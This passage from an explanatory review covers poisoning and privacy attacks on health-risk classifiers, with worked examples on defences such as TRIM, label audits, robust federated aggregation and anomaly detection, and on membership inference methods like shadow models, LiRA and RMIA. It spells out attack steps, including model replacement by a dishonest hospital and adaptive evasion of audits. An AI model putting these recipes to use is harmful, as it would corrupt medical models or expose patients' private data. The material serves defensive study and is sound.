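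TRIM can also remove genuine records when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as hospital admission. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar residents, 100 were admitted and no attacker has tampered with the data. A well-fitted model gives each resident a score of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30 for someone who was admitted and 0.11 for someone who wasn't. If the service tells TRIM to remove 50 records, all 50 will be real admissions because they have the highest loss. The estimated risk will then fall from 10% to 50 out of 950, or 5.3%, an error about as harmful as a successful attack.

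An adaptive attacker could exploit this. In the subgroup with 20 genuine patients and 30 fakes, most records are labelled "not admitted", so a model that fits the group gives it a low score. The ten genuine admissions then have the largest losses, and TRIM would normally delete them before any of the fakes.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Some defences come with a certified bound, which is a proof that no attack of a given size can do more than a given amount of damage. Jagielski and colleagues prove one for the problem that TRIM tries to solve. Let α be the number of fakes divided by the number of genuine records. For ordinary linear regression, the average squared error on a set of (1 − α) × n genuine records is then at most

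1 + α / (1 − α)

times what it would have been without the attack. With 1,000 genuine patients and 200 fakes, α is 0.2 and the limit is 1.25 times the normal error.

The bound holds whichever fake records the attacker chooses, but it covers only 800 of the 1,000 genuine patients. The other 200 could get very inaccurate predictions, and they might all belong to the same minority. The bound also assumes that TRIM finds the best possible set of records, when it may find one that is only better than similar sets.

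Voting gives a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a service uses a fixed rule to sort its records into 50 parts, trains a separate model on each part, and phones a resident if more than half of the models recommend it. Each added record affects only one model. If the vote is 35 to 15 in favour of phoning, the attacker must change at least ten votes to prevent the call, so nine fake records can't do it, whatever they contain, though thirty might. This protection also disadvantages rare patients, because at least 30 of the 50 models would be trained without anyone from a subgroup of 20.

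### Auditing labels

A label audit looks for records whose label doesn't fit the rest of the record. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested audits against a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing labels alone. The attacker had relabelled 1,500 of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles.

The study's best audit used a public image model that had not been trained on these labels. The audit averaged the pictures in each class, then flagged any picture that resembled another class more than its own. The model had to be independent of the labels. On pictures of dogs relabelled as cats, a simpler audit that compares each picture with its nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing, and 0.967 with features from the independent model.

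The amount of good data lost varied widely. In an attack that made trucks look like deer, the best audit deleted 69 correctly labelled pictures to find 90% of the false labels, while an older method called SPECTRE deleted 8,555. The best audit had to delete 2,082 when the pictures were of dogs and cats, which look more alike.

Dey and Islam also retrained the model after each audit and found that a better detector doesn't always produce a safer model. On the dog and cat pictures, an audit called Confident Learning had the higher AUC, 0.959 against 0.951. But after retraining without the records it flagged, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time, compared with 26% for the best audit. This can happen because AUC depends on the whole ranking, while the service deletes only the records at the top.

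An adaptive attacker then chose which labels to change so that they stayed below the best audit's alarm level, and that audit found 1.4% of the false labels. The simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of them, although it had done worse against the original attack. But when the service switched to the neighbour check and retrained its model, the model was not measurably safer.

False labels are harder to spot in hospital admissions data than in pictures. A truck labelled as a deer is plainly wrong, but people with a risk score of 0.16 are sometimes admitted. A health service would do better to compare labels with the original hospital files. Checking a random 1% of the labels would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of 20 flipped ones. The service should therefore check a larger share of labels in small groups, where a few false labels do the most damage.

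### Training on altered records

Deleting bad training data does nothing to stop evasion. Adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to fool by including the attacker in the training problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all records, of the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed change δ can cause

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. For each record, the software searches for the allowed change that increases the model's loss the most, for example with projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered records, and repeats both steps. Training takes much longer because the search runs before every adjustment.

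The worked example shows another drawback. If the 60-year-old smoker was later admitted, the ordinary loss is 0.20. If only the smoking answer can be changed, the worst case is a denial, which lowers the score to 0.62 and raises the loss to 0.47. For someone who was not admitted, the worst case is a false claim to smoke. If people can give either answer regardless of the truth, a nonzero smoking weight can only increase the worst-case loss, so training sets the weight to zero. Lies about smoking then no longer affect the model, but it gets worse at finding honest smokers who need help. The service could keep the field by verifying the answers, which might be cheaper than missing those smokers.

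Elnawawy and colleagues note that adversarial training and similar techniques often make models less accurate on unaltered data. These techniques also protect only against the kinds of change that engineers included in training. A model trained to withstand false answers about smoking can still fail when records of hospital visits are missing. In a benchmark of models for tabular data that focuses on adversarial training, Simonetto and colleagues found that engineers can choose the wrong defence if their tests ignore the validity rules.

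### One dishonest hospital in a federation

Federated learning makes most of these checks harder because the hospitals do not share their records. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it on its own records and returns an update to the weights, and the server averages the updates.

Suppose 49 honest hospitals each send an update that raises the smoking weight by 0.02, and a fiftieth, which has many false labels, sends an update of −0.10. The average is (49 × 0.02 − 0.10) / 50 = 0.0176, so the false labels have little effect. The main argument that federated learning resists crude poisoning is that the honest hospitals dilute it and correct what remains in the next round.

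A hospital can overcome the dilution by tampering with the update itself. If it sends −25.98, the average becomes −0.5, and the model treats smokers as much healthier than they are. Researchers call this attack model replacement. It multiplies the harmful update by roughly the number of participants.

Robust aggregation replaces the simple average with a rule that is harder for one participant to dominate. The median of the 50 updates is still 0.02, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size. With a limit of 0.05, the average is 0.0186. Krum compares whole updates and uses the one closest to most of the others. FLTrust trains a model on a small trusted dataset held by the server, then gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the server's own update.

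*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, using pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. It also varied the training method and how much the participants' data differed, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages for the digits, where accuracy was 95.1% without an attack. Most of the attacks in the last column are backdoors.

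| Defence | Accuracy when attackers tamper with updates | Success of attacks that use poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| CRFL | 68.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Krum reduced the success of poisoned data by more than half, but did worse than a plain average when attackers tampered with updates. Norm clipping did the reverse. FLAME, which groups similar updates, clips them and adds random noise, helped against both. CRFL comes with a certificate against backdoors, but the certificate covers only attacks up to a stated size, and on these tests CRFL was hardly better than no defence.

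The benchmark also supports part of the argument about dilution. Averaged over the defences, simple label flipping succeeded 26.6% of the time on the digits and 9.1% on the other pictures, while a standard backdoor succeeded 73.3% and 74.2% of the time. Honest participants' records counteract flipped labels because they include correct ones, but they don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues apply their estimate of a few hundred poisoned records to federations too, and argue that one of 50 institutions could supply enough for a backdoor. The benchmark doesn't test this on health records.

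Real hospitals also differ from one another, so an honest update can look suspicious. If five of the 50 hospitals serve places where smoking is more harmful, perhaps because of old industrial dust, they might each send +0.30. The median stays at 0.02, so those five updates have no effect on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found almost no robust defences when participants' data differed. Against tampered updates, only FLTrust kept accuracy at about 80%.

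FLTrust depends on the server having clean data that resemble the participants'. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, call this kind of assumption unrealistic when discussing federated learning on network data. A national health agency might assemble such data by carefully checking a few thousand records, but these would have to include enough of the unusual patients whom the other rules ignore.

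*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a trusted dataset by learning what normal updates look like during the first rounds of training. In tests that included tabular data, it improved accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%. But it assumes that nobody attacks during those rounds, so a hospital that was dishonest from the start could help define what counts as normal.

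Adaptive attackers can also keep harmful updates within the normal range. In the A Little Is Enough attack, a few dishonest participants estimate how much honest updates vary and send harmful ones just inside that spread. The attack cut average accuracy on the digits from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on the other pictures only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to poor tuning, so it offers little reassurance.

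### Checking live data

Range and consistency checks are the easiest defence to apply once a model is in use. They stop impossible values and mismatched fields, whether deliberate or accidental, but not an attack that obeys the rules, such as a smoker ticking "non-smoker". *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) counted only two published evasion attacks that could obey rules linking one field to another, but others have followed.

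Anomaly detectors look for less obvious problems by learning what genuine readings look like and flagging anything too different before it reaches the risk model. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that because patients vary so much, a detector trained on all of them learns to treat too broad a range of readings as normal and misses attacks.

The ROAST method first simulates an attack on each patient's data. It scores the attack's impact over time by squaring the change in each reading and weighting it by how strongly that reading is linked to the outcome. It then sorts the patients into two groups and trains the detector only on the group with the lower impact, adding simulated attacks on those patients as examples.

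Compared with training on everyone's genuine data, ROAST increased the share of attacks caught by a relative average of 16.2% when the attacker could not see the risk model, and by a relative 3.93% when the attacker could. In a wider set of tests, it caught about 72% of attacks on patients in the low-impact group and 71% of attacks on the others. Against projected gradient descent, it caught 62% of attacks, compared with 65% for a detector trained on all patients with simulated attacks added.

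The largest improvement, 89.8%, came from intensive-care data in which the attacker falsified pacemaker rates. The false values were between 150 and 200 beats a minute and the highest genuine value was 130, so a simple range check would have caught them.

Elnawawy and colleagues say that their attacker does not know about the detector and does not try to avoid it. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could accept a weaker attack in exchange for a lower chance of detection. ROAST's results therefore show how well it detects attackers who are unaware of it.

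Detectors can also flag genuine readings from people whose bodies behave unusually. In hospital data used for predicting sepsis, a standard outlier test flagged an average of 4.77% of each patient's genuine readings, but 37.2% of one patient's. A service that automatically discarded flagged readings would lose this data, and unusual readings are often the ones that show a patient is seriously ill.

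ROAST doesn't delete readings, but it left 72% of the patients in the sepsis data out of the detector's training. Elnawawy and colleagues checked that the detector still caught attacks on the excluded patients, but did not report separately whether those patients had more false alarms. For one type of detector, overall precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) fell from 60% to 39% in one test.

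False alarms would be a much bigger problem in everyday use, where attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million readings and 100 are false. A detector that catches 70% of the false readings and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would raise 70 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Staff could not investigate every alarm and would probably start to ignore them. In a safer design, the service keeps the flagged reading, requests a second measurement, and never removes someone from the call list just because their data look strange.

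### Comparing several models

A service can also run several models and look for disagreement between them. Abtahi and colleagues propose doing this with MEDLEY, a framework that combines models of different designs, from different companies or from different years, and shows staff where their answers differ instead of averaging the answers.

Some disagreement is normal. Abtahi and colleagues put it at 3–5% of cases even among expert radiologists. MEDLEY would first measure the usual level of disagreement and then monitor for a sudden change, especially in one group of patients. If this year's model gives the residents of one village an average score of 0.20 and last year's gave them 0.50, someone should check the new training records. The change might still have a harmless cause, such as a new clinic that keeps people out of hospital.

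The idea is plausible, but Abtahi and colleagues describe their configurations as theoretical and unvalidated. They have not measured how much computing the configurations need, how many alerts they would raise or how many of those alerts would be false. An adaptive attacker could shift the scores slightly at each retraining, so that successive versions differ little. A backdoor would cause no disagreement between models until someone used the trigger. Models from three companies would all give the same wrong answer if they had learned from the same falsified registry.

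## Can an outsider tell whether a person's record trained the model?

In a membership inference attack, an outsider who already holds a person's record uses the model's answer to judge whether the model trained on it. Checks on incoming data can't stop this attack because the outsider changes nothing. Against well-trained models, the attack fails for most people and works well for a few. Two papers disagree about how much those few matter. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect success against some individual patients. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that the attack is a weak threat under realistic conditions.

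### Why training leaves a trace

Models tend to have a slightly lower loss on their training records than on new ones. The size of the gap depends on how many similar people are in the data.

Suppose a model can give each group of similar residents its own score. In a group of 1,000 people with 100 admissions, the score is 100/1,000. If the service removes one admitted person's record and retrains the model, the score becomes 99/999 and the logit falls by 0.01. In a group of 20 people with ten admissions, the same removal changes the score from 10/20 to 9/19, and the logit falls by 0.11. One person's record has about ten times as much effect on the logit in the small group, just as a few fake records do more damage there.

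A large neural network can also learn details that are true of only one training record. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model perform better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting makes membership inference easier, but the attack can succeed without it. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked models that performed about equally well on training data and new data. They looked for unusual records, since these have the most distinctive effect on a model. On a cancer dataset, they chose five patients with such records and inferred their presence with 89% precision, though in only 3.2% of the models. In another dataset, they detected one person's record by querying the model with other, related records, although querying it with the record itself had never worked.

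### When membership is a secret

The attacker needs a copy of the person's record, and a successful attack shows that the person belongs to the group the developers drew their data from. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from people with cancer, which uses routine blood tests to predict whether a patient will respond to immunotherapy. An employer who had someone's blood results and could show that they were in the training data would learn that the person had cancer, which the blood results alone might not reveal.

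Revealing that a person's record trained a model is usually harmless when the training data cover a general population. If a health service trains its model on every adult registered with a doctor in a city, a person's presence in the data shows only that they were registered there. Many datasets reveal more. Presence in one hospital's emergency records shows that a person went there, which could matter to someone hiding from a violent partner.

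Geneticists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's genome could use a genetic study's published summary statistics to tell whether that person had taken part. According to Long and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health responded by removing all such summary data from its public websites.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This is different from learning a general fact from the model. If a model shows that smokers are more likely to be admitted, anyone can use that fact to make a guess about a smoker, whether or not the smoker's record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that no useful model could prevent such guesses,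 so they ask what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

### The attack on Texas hospital data

Shokri and colleagues introduced the standard approach, which uses reference models (they called them shadow models). An attacker can't see which records trained the real model, but can train imitations and know exactly what went into each one. Their attack has four steps:

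1. Collect records similar to the real training data, or generate them from population statistics or by querying the real model.
2. Train several reference models on different samples of these records.
3. Ask each reference model about records it trained on and records it didn't, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train another classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, then apply it to the real model's answer about the target.

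The attackers tested their method on records of hospital stays released by the Texas health department. The model they attacked predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had received. It was built with a Google service whose workings were hidden, and trained on 10,000 records with 6,170 yes-or-no fields each. The attackers used ten reference models.

Half the records in the test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's precision, meaning the share of people it called members who really were, exceeded 70% for half of the procedures and 85% for more than 20 of them. But the model was overfitted, with an accuracy of 66% on its training data and 51% on new data. Jebreel and colleagues, in their review of the field, put the attack's overall true positive rate at 86% and its false positive rate at about 39%. At those rates, if one candidate in ten were a member,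 only about 20% of the people it flagged would be members.

### Testing one record at a time

An even simpler attack uses no reference models and labels any record with a low loss a member. It can wrongly flag people who are easy to predict. A healthy 25-year-old, for example, will have a low loss under almost any sensible model, including one that wasn't trained on their record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable.

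Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure these attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first seriously harms anyone. They therefore measure how many people in the training data an attack finds while its false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%.

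Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), asks how a model would treat this particular record if it had trained on it, and if it hadn't:

1. Train many reference models, half with the target record in their training data and half without it.
2. Ask each one for the probability it gives to the record's correct outcome, and convert that probability to a logit.
3. Fit one bell curve to the logits from models that trained on the record and another to the logits from models that didn't.
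4. Ask the real model about the record once, and convert its answer to a logit.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. This is the likelihood ratio.
6. Call the person a member if the ratio is above a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

The second step uses logits because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 and don't form a bell curve.

Suppose that the logits average 3 for models trained on a patient's record and 1 for models that weren't, with a variance of 1 in both cases. These averages correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73 for the correct outcome. If the real model's answer has a logit of 3, the likelihood ratio is e², which means this answer is about 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data. If the attacker started with a 10% chance of membership, or odds of 1 to 9, this answer raises it to only 45%,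 or odds of 7.4 to 9.

Attacks identify far more training records when they set a separate threshold for each record, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes. With 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images in a standard dataset, while the simple loss attack identified none.

The full attack requires the attacker to train new reference models for each new target record. An "offline" version takes less computation: the attacker trains reference models in advance, all without the target record, then measures how unlikely the real model's confidence would be if it had not trained on the record either.

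### Getting by with one or two reference models

An attacker can't estimate a bell curve well from one or two reference models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which avoids this problem by comparing the target record with other people's records.

For each record, the attacker divides the probability that the real model gives to the correct outcome by the average probability from the reference models. Call this ratio r. A high r means that the real model fits the record unusually well. RMIA then calculates:

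membership score = share of comparison records z for which r(target) / r(z) ≥ γ

The comparison records are random people from a similar population, and γ, a number of at least 1, sets how much higher the target's r must be than a comparison record's for the target to win. Suppose the real model gives the target's correct outcome a probability of 0.95 and the reference average is 0.76, so r is 1.25. For one comparison record, the same two values are 0.84 and 0.80, so r is 1.05, and the target wins if γ is 1. If the target wins against 970 of 1,000 comparison records, its score is 0.97. With γ at 1, calling everyone with at least this score a member should give a false positive rate of about 3%.

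In the offline version, the attacker scales up the reference models' average for the target record, because those models never trained on it. The attacker doesn't need to know whether any comparison record was in the training data.

On one image dataset, RMIA with a single reference model had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA. Using 127 reference models raised RMIA's AUC only to 0.72, but increased the share of members it found at a false positive rate of 0.01% from 1.2% to 4.2%. An attack with few reference models can thus come close to the best average performance while missing most of the people whom an attack with many could identify with confidence. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also found that every attack they tried got worse when the reference models were trained on data from a different source.

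### An audit of individual patients

Knolle and colleagues applied these methods to seven medical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The emergency-department dataset is closest to the health-risk classifiers used in public health. It holds 418,007 records from 201,213 patients of a Boston hospital, and the models used 64 fields to predict whether each patient would be admitted.

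Earlier audits usually attacked one model and averaged the results over all records. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 100. They compared the two sets of logits for each record:

record AUC = Φ((mean in − mean out) / √(variance in + variance out))

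Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the patient with mean logits of 3 and 1 and variances of 1, the result is Φ(2 / √2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. A model trained on this patient's record would be more confident than one trained without it about 92% of the time.

Simple models give much lower AUCs. In the group of 1,000 residents, one admitted person's record moves the logit by 0.01, while random variation in who else is in the training data moves it by about 0.1. The formula gives an AUC of about 0.53 for this group and only about 0.57 for the group of 20. The example classifier, which has just five numbers to fit and no field for group membership, would reveal even less about most people. An AUC of 0.92 requires a model flexible enough to fit one patient's record almost as a special case.

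Many patients had several records. Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker who identifies one record as training data has learned that the patient was in the training set. They also kept each patient's records together when choosing the training halves, because separating those records had made the risk look too low in early tests.

In every dataset, average success was close to guessing, but a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. Taking the highest of several estimates inflates the scores a little. With about 100 models on each side, the error in one record's AUC is roughly 0.04 when the true value is 0.5, so a patient with ten harmless records might score about 0.56 by luck, but luck can't plausibly explain scores of 0.95.

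An attacker with only part of a patient's record could still sometimes tell that it had trained the model. In one test on the emergency data, the attacker knew 20 of the 64 fields, covering age, sex, main complaints and the vital signs taken on arrival. A relative or employer might find these in a discharge letter. In a test on electrocardiograms, the attacker had one of the twelve leads. The attacks were generally less successful with partial records, but some patients still had high scores.

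### Two public X-ray models

The 200-model audit measures how exposed a patient is to a well-equipped attacker. To see what a poorly equipped attacker could do, Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on the CheXpert dataset from Stanford and the other on MIMIC-CXR from Boston. They used RMIA with 500 comparison records for each target and a single reference model that somebody else had already trained on a third dataset. The attacker needed no training data from either hospital and no specialised processor.

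The test's AUC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston model. For each model, the test used 25,000 X-rays from that model's hospital as members and 25,000 from the other hospital as non-members. Knolle and colleagues caution that this difference between the groups, called distribution shift, makes the figures hard to compare with those from standard tests, which draw members and non-members from the same data. They add that a real attacker would also face distribution shift.

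This makes the figures weak evidence of membership inference in the strict sense. A model trained on Stanford X-rays may be more confident about any Stanford X-ray, including one it has never seen, because the images come from the same machines and similar patients. Part of the AUC could therefore reflect which hospital an X-ray came from. A better test would compare Stanford patients in the training data with Stanford patients who were left out.

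### Larger models and smaller groups

Risk grew with the size of the model. On the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted how many patients had an AUC of at least 0.95:

| Model | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
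| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The larger models were also better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have reason to choose them. Knolle and colleagues link this to a theory that a model must memorise some rare cases to do well on similar cases later.

The jump to one in ten has more than one possible cause. The last model also used more detailed images than the one above it. To save computing time, the researchers tuned the training settings on the small network and reused them for the others, so the large models may have been more overfitted than carefully tuned ones would be. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as one patient. On the much larger Stanford X-ray dataset, risk also rose with model size but was generally lower.

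Knolle and colleagues then looked at who was in the most vulnerable 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, some groups appeared more often than their share of the whole dataset would predict:

- Records of patients insured by Medicaid, the US public scheme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often.
- Records of Black patients appeared 31% more often.
- Records of patients diagnosed with cancer appeared 18% more often.

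An increase of 126% means that a group that makes up 5% of all records would make up 11.3% of the most vulnerable ones. The differences were larger in the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, although the models predicted only breast density and never received information about tumours.

Group size is part of the explanation. The most over-represented groups usually made up less than 20% of a dataset's records, which fits the calculation for the group of 20. But the correlation between size and risk was only weak to moderate, so other factors must matter too. In the mammogram data, differences in breast density probably account for some of the apparent differences between races.

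These percentages show how the risk is distributed, not how high it is. A dataset always has a most vulnerable 1%, even if nobody in it is in much danger. The significance tests are also based on records rather than people. Patients with many visits contribute several similar records, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. Correcting for this is unlikely to erase an increase as large as Medicaid's, but the 18% for cancer deserves more caution.

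### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, in 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset, and asked whether they would work outside the laboratory. They argue that an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions, the first about the data and the rest about the attack.

| Condition | What it requires | How many met it |
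|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | Data that cover a whole population, no conflicting confidential values among matching records, and an attacker with plausible knowledge | No dataset covered its whole population |
| No overfitting | Training accuracy at most 10 percentage points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 pairings with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published | 12 of the 50 pairings with enough information |
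| Reliable inference | Some members found with almost no false positives, and at least 95% weighted precision | 16 of 61 pairings |
| Reasonable cost | In most cases, no more than one additional model | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions. Researchers had mostly chosen models that no one would deploy, or used more computing power than Jebreel and colleagues consider realistic.

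Weighted precision is the most useful idea in the review. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but in real life most candidates are non-members. If p is the share of candidates who were in the training data, then

weighted precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, so p is 10%, and that an attack has a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%. It flags 10 of the 1,000 members and 9 of the 9,000 non-members. Only 10 of the 19 people it flags, or about 53%, are members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would have a precision of 91%.

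*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), an experimental paper from the same research group, supports the argument. It gave the attacker 256 reference models but trained the target models with standard measures against overfitting. On one image dataset, these measures cut the share of training images that LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images cut it to 0.5%. In this case, accuracy on new images improved along with privacy, rising from 93.6% to 97.0%.

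They also didn't let the attacker set the threshold using the real model's answers about its own training data, as many studies do. A real attacker has to set the threshold from reference models, and it doesn't transfer perfectly to the real one. When the target false positive rate was 0.001% and 10% of candidates were members, LiRA's average precision was 99% against the original models, 91% against those with measures against overfitting, and 71% against those that also started from a pretrained network. When 1% of candidates were members, the figures were 95%, 67% and 49%.

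The attack didn't consistently flag the same records. Over twelve runs that differed only in their random starting points, it flagged 4,833 records at least once, but only 367 every time. Ranking the records by vulnerability gave more stable results. These experiments used pictures and shopping records, so they don't show how much the same measures would protect patients.

### Must the training data cover a whole population?

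Jebreel and colleagues' argument depends heavily on their first condition, that the training data must cover a whole population. They reason that if the data are only a sample, someone outside it may look just like the target, so the target can plausibly deny being the person in the data. If the data cover everyone, as a census does, membership is already known. They call this a paradox because an attack seems unable to reveal anything useful in either case.

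The argument holds when an attacker has a few common facts and the dataset contains people with many different conditions. Dozens of smokers in a large city might share the 60-year-old smoker's age, BMI and number of emergency visits. A model that uses only those four fields would give them all the same prediction, so an attacker could not tell which of them was in its training data.

Training on only some of the people with a disease doesn't protect the privacy of those included. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 500 of the 20,000 people with HIV in its region. An attacker has a detailed record that matches nobody else, and correctly infers that its owner was one of the 500, which reveals that the person has HIV. The 19,500 patients outside the training data don't make this any less certain, and the person's only plausible defence is that the attack might be wrong. Partial coverage only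 prevents those other patients from being exposed this way.

When the training data covers a whole population, membership is trivial to determine only if the attacker already knows that the person belongs to that population. If the hospital used a register of everyone in the region with HIV, for example, outsiders still wouldn't know who was in it.

Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They give HIV and cancer cohorts as examples of sensitive membership, and describe such a cohort as a dataset whose members all share one confidential value. Matching records in such a cohort therefore can't have conflicting values. It is reasonable to require that the data cover the whole population for some attempts to learn an unknown attribute, but not for membership inference in general.

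### How the other assumptions hold up

A model can meet the overfitting condition and still be vulnerable to membership attacks, because the condition compares accuracy on training and new data, while the attacks use the model's confidence. In the experiments by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, the original picture model had an accuracy gap of only 6.3 percentage points, so it would meet the condition. Yet its average loss was 71 times as high on new pictures as on training pictures, and the LiRA attack identified a tenth of the training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A health service that checked only accuracy could miss this vulnerability.

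The condition on computation is too strict for small models. Jebreel and colleagues judge LiRA too computationally demanding for most realistic settings because it needs 32 to 256 reference models. Carlini and colleagues report that one of their image models took six minutes to train, so 256 would take about 26 hours. A model for records with a few dozen fields would usually take less time. The attack on the public X-ray models required no training.

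Missing information also explains some of the failures in the review. The review reports that LiRA found 33.2% of the members in the Texas hospital data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in ten is a member, the weighted precision is 97%, which meets the reliability condition. But the reviewers found no accuracy figures for the model, so they couldn't judge the conditions on overfitting and competitiveness. Carlini and colleagues themselves thought this dataset was too simple to support general lessons.

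The audit by Knolle and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that a patient's AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false positives to be useful. Carlini and colleagues make the same objection to AUCs that average over records. For the patient with an AUC of 0.92, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires a logit of at least 4.09. Only about 14% of models trained on the record would reach that logit, so an attacker who can query only a single real model would usually miss this patient.

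When the attack does flag the patient, though, it is much more likely to be right than the average attack in the earlier example. The table shows the chance that a flagged person is a member:

| Chance of membership before the attack | Average attack (TPR 1%, FPR 0.1%) | The patient with an AUC of 0.92 (TPR 14%, FPR 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 94% |
| 1% | 9% | 58% |

The last column assumes that the attacker knows the two bell curves exactly, which requires many reference models trained on very similar data. It also assumes that the attacker has the record, knows its true outcome and receives an exact score. A resident of north-east London who learns only whether a coach phoned could not carry out this attack.

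The right prior probability that a person's record is in the training data depends on what the attacker already knows. For a general hospital dataset it may be high, because the attacker may know that the target was a patient there, but in that case membership reveals little. For an HIV cohort it is very low for a random member of the public but much higher for someone seen entering the clinic.

### What the two sides disagree about

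The two papers measure different things, and their results are compatible. Knolle and colleagues also found that attacks on well-trained models have low success on average. Jebreel and colleagues accept that some records may remain vulnerable even when a model isn't overfitted. Both groups treat membership in a disease-specific cohort as sensitive.

They disagree about how certain an attacker has to be before a patient is harmed. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% precision, so that a flagged person can't plausibly deny having been in the data. That standard is sensible for a court, but an insurer or a blackmailer might act on much less. In the example with 10,000 candidates, being flagged raises the chance that someone was in the data from 10% to 53%. Jebreel and colleagues concede that such results could provide leads for further investigation. Elsewhere they say that an effective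 attack should significantly shift the attacker's belief, as this one does.

They also disagree about which risk patients should bear, given the uncertainty. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls or differentially private training for vulnerable models, because average figures don't show which patients are at greatest risk. Jebreel and colleagues object that the noise added by such training can make diagnoses less accurate, and that even a 1% loss of accuracy could have serious consequences for people with rare diseases. The same patients may face both risks, since people with unusual records are the easiest to identify and the hardest for a model to learn about.

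Researchers could narrow the gap by testing the most exposed patients in the emergency-department data. They would attack a single well-trained model, using thresholds set only from reference models, and report weighted precision for starting chances of 10% and 1%. Neither group has published that result.

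## Can an outsider learn a private fact from a model's outputs?

An outsider can sometimes learn a private fact from a model's outputs, but the model often contributes less than the attack's success rate suggests. Trying to find out whether a particular person smokes, for example, is attribute inference, and it can succeed in three ways. The person's score may depend so closely on smoking that it reveals whether they smoke. The model may behave differently because the person's record, including the true answer, was in its training data. Or most people of that age and medical history may smoke, so the outsider could make the same guess about anyone like them. Keeping the person's record out of the training data protects them only against the second.

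### Working backwards from a score

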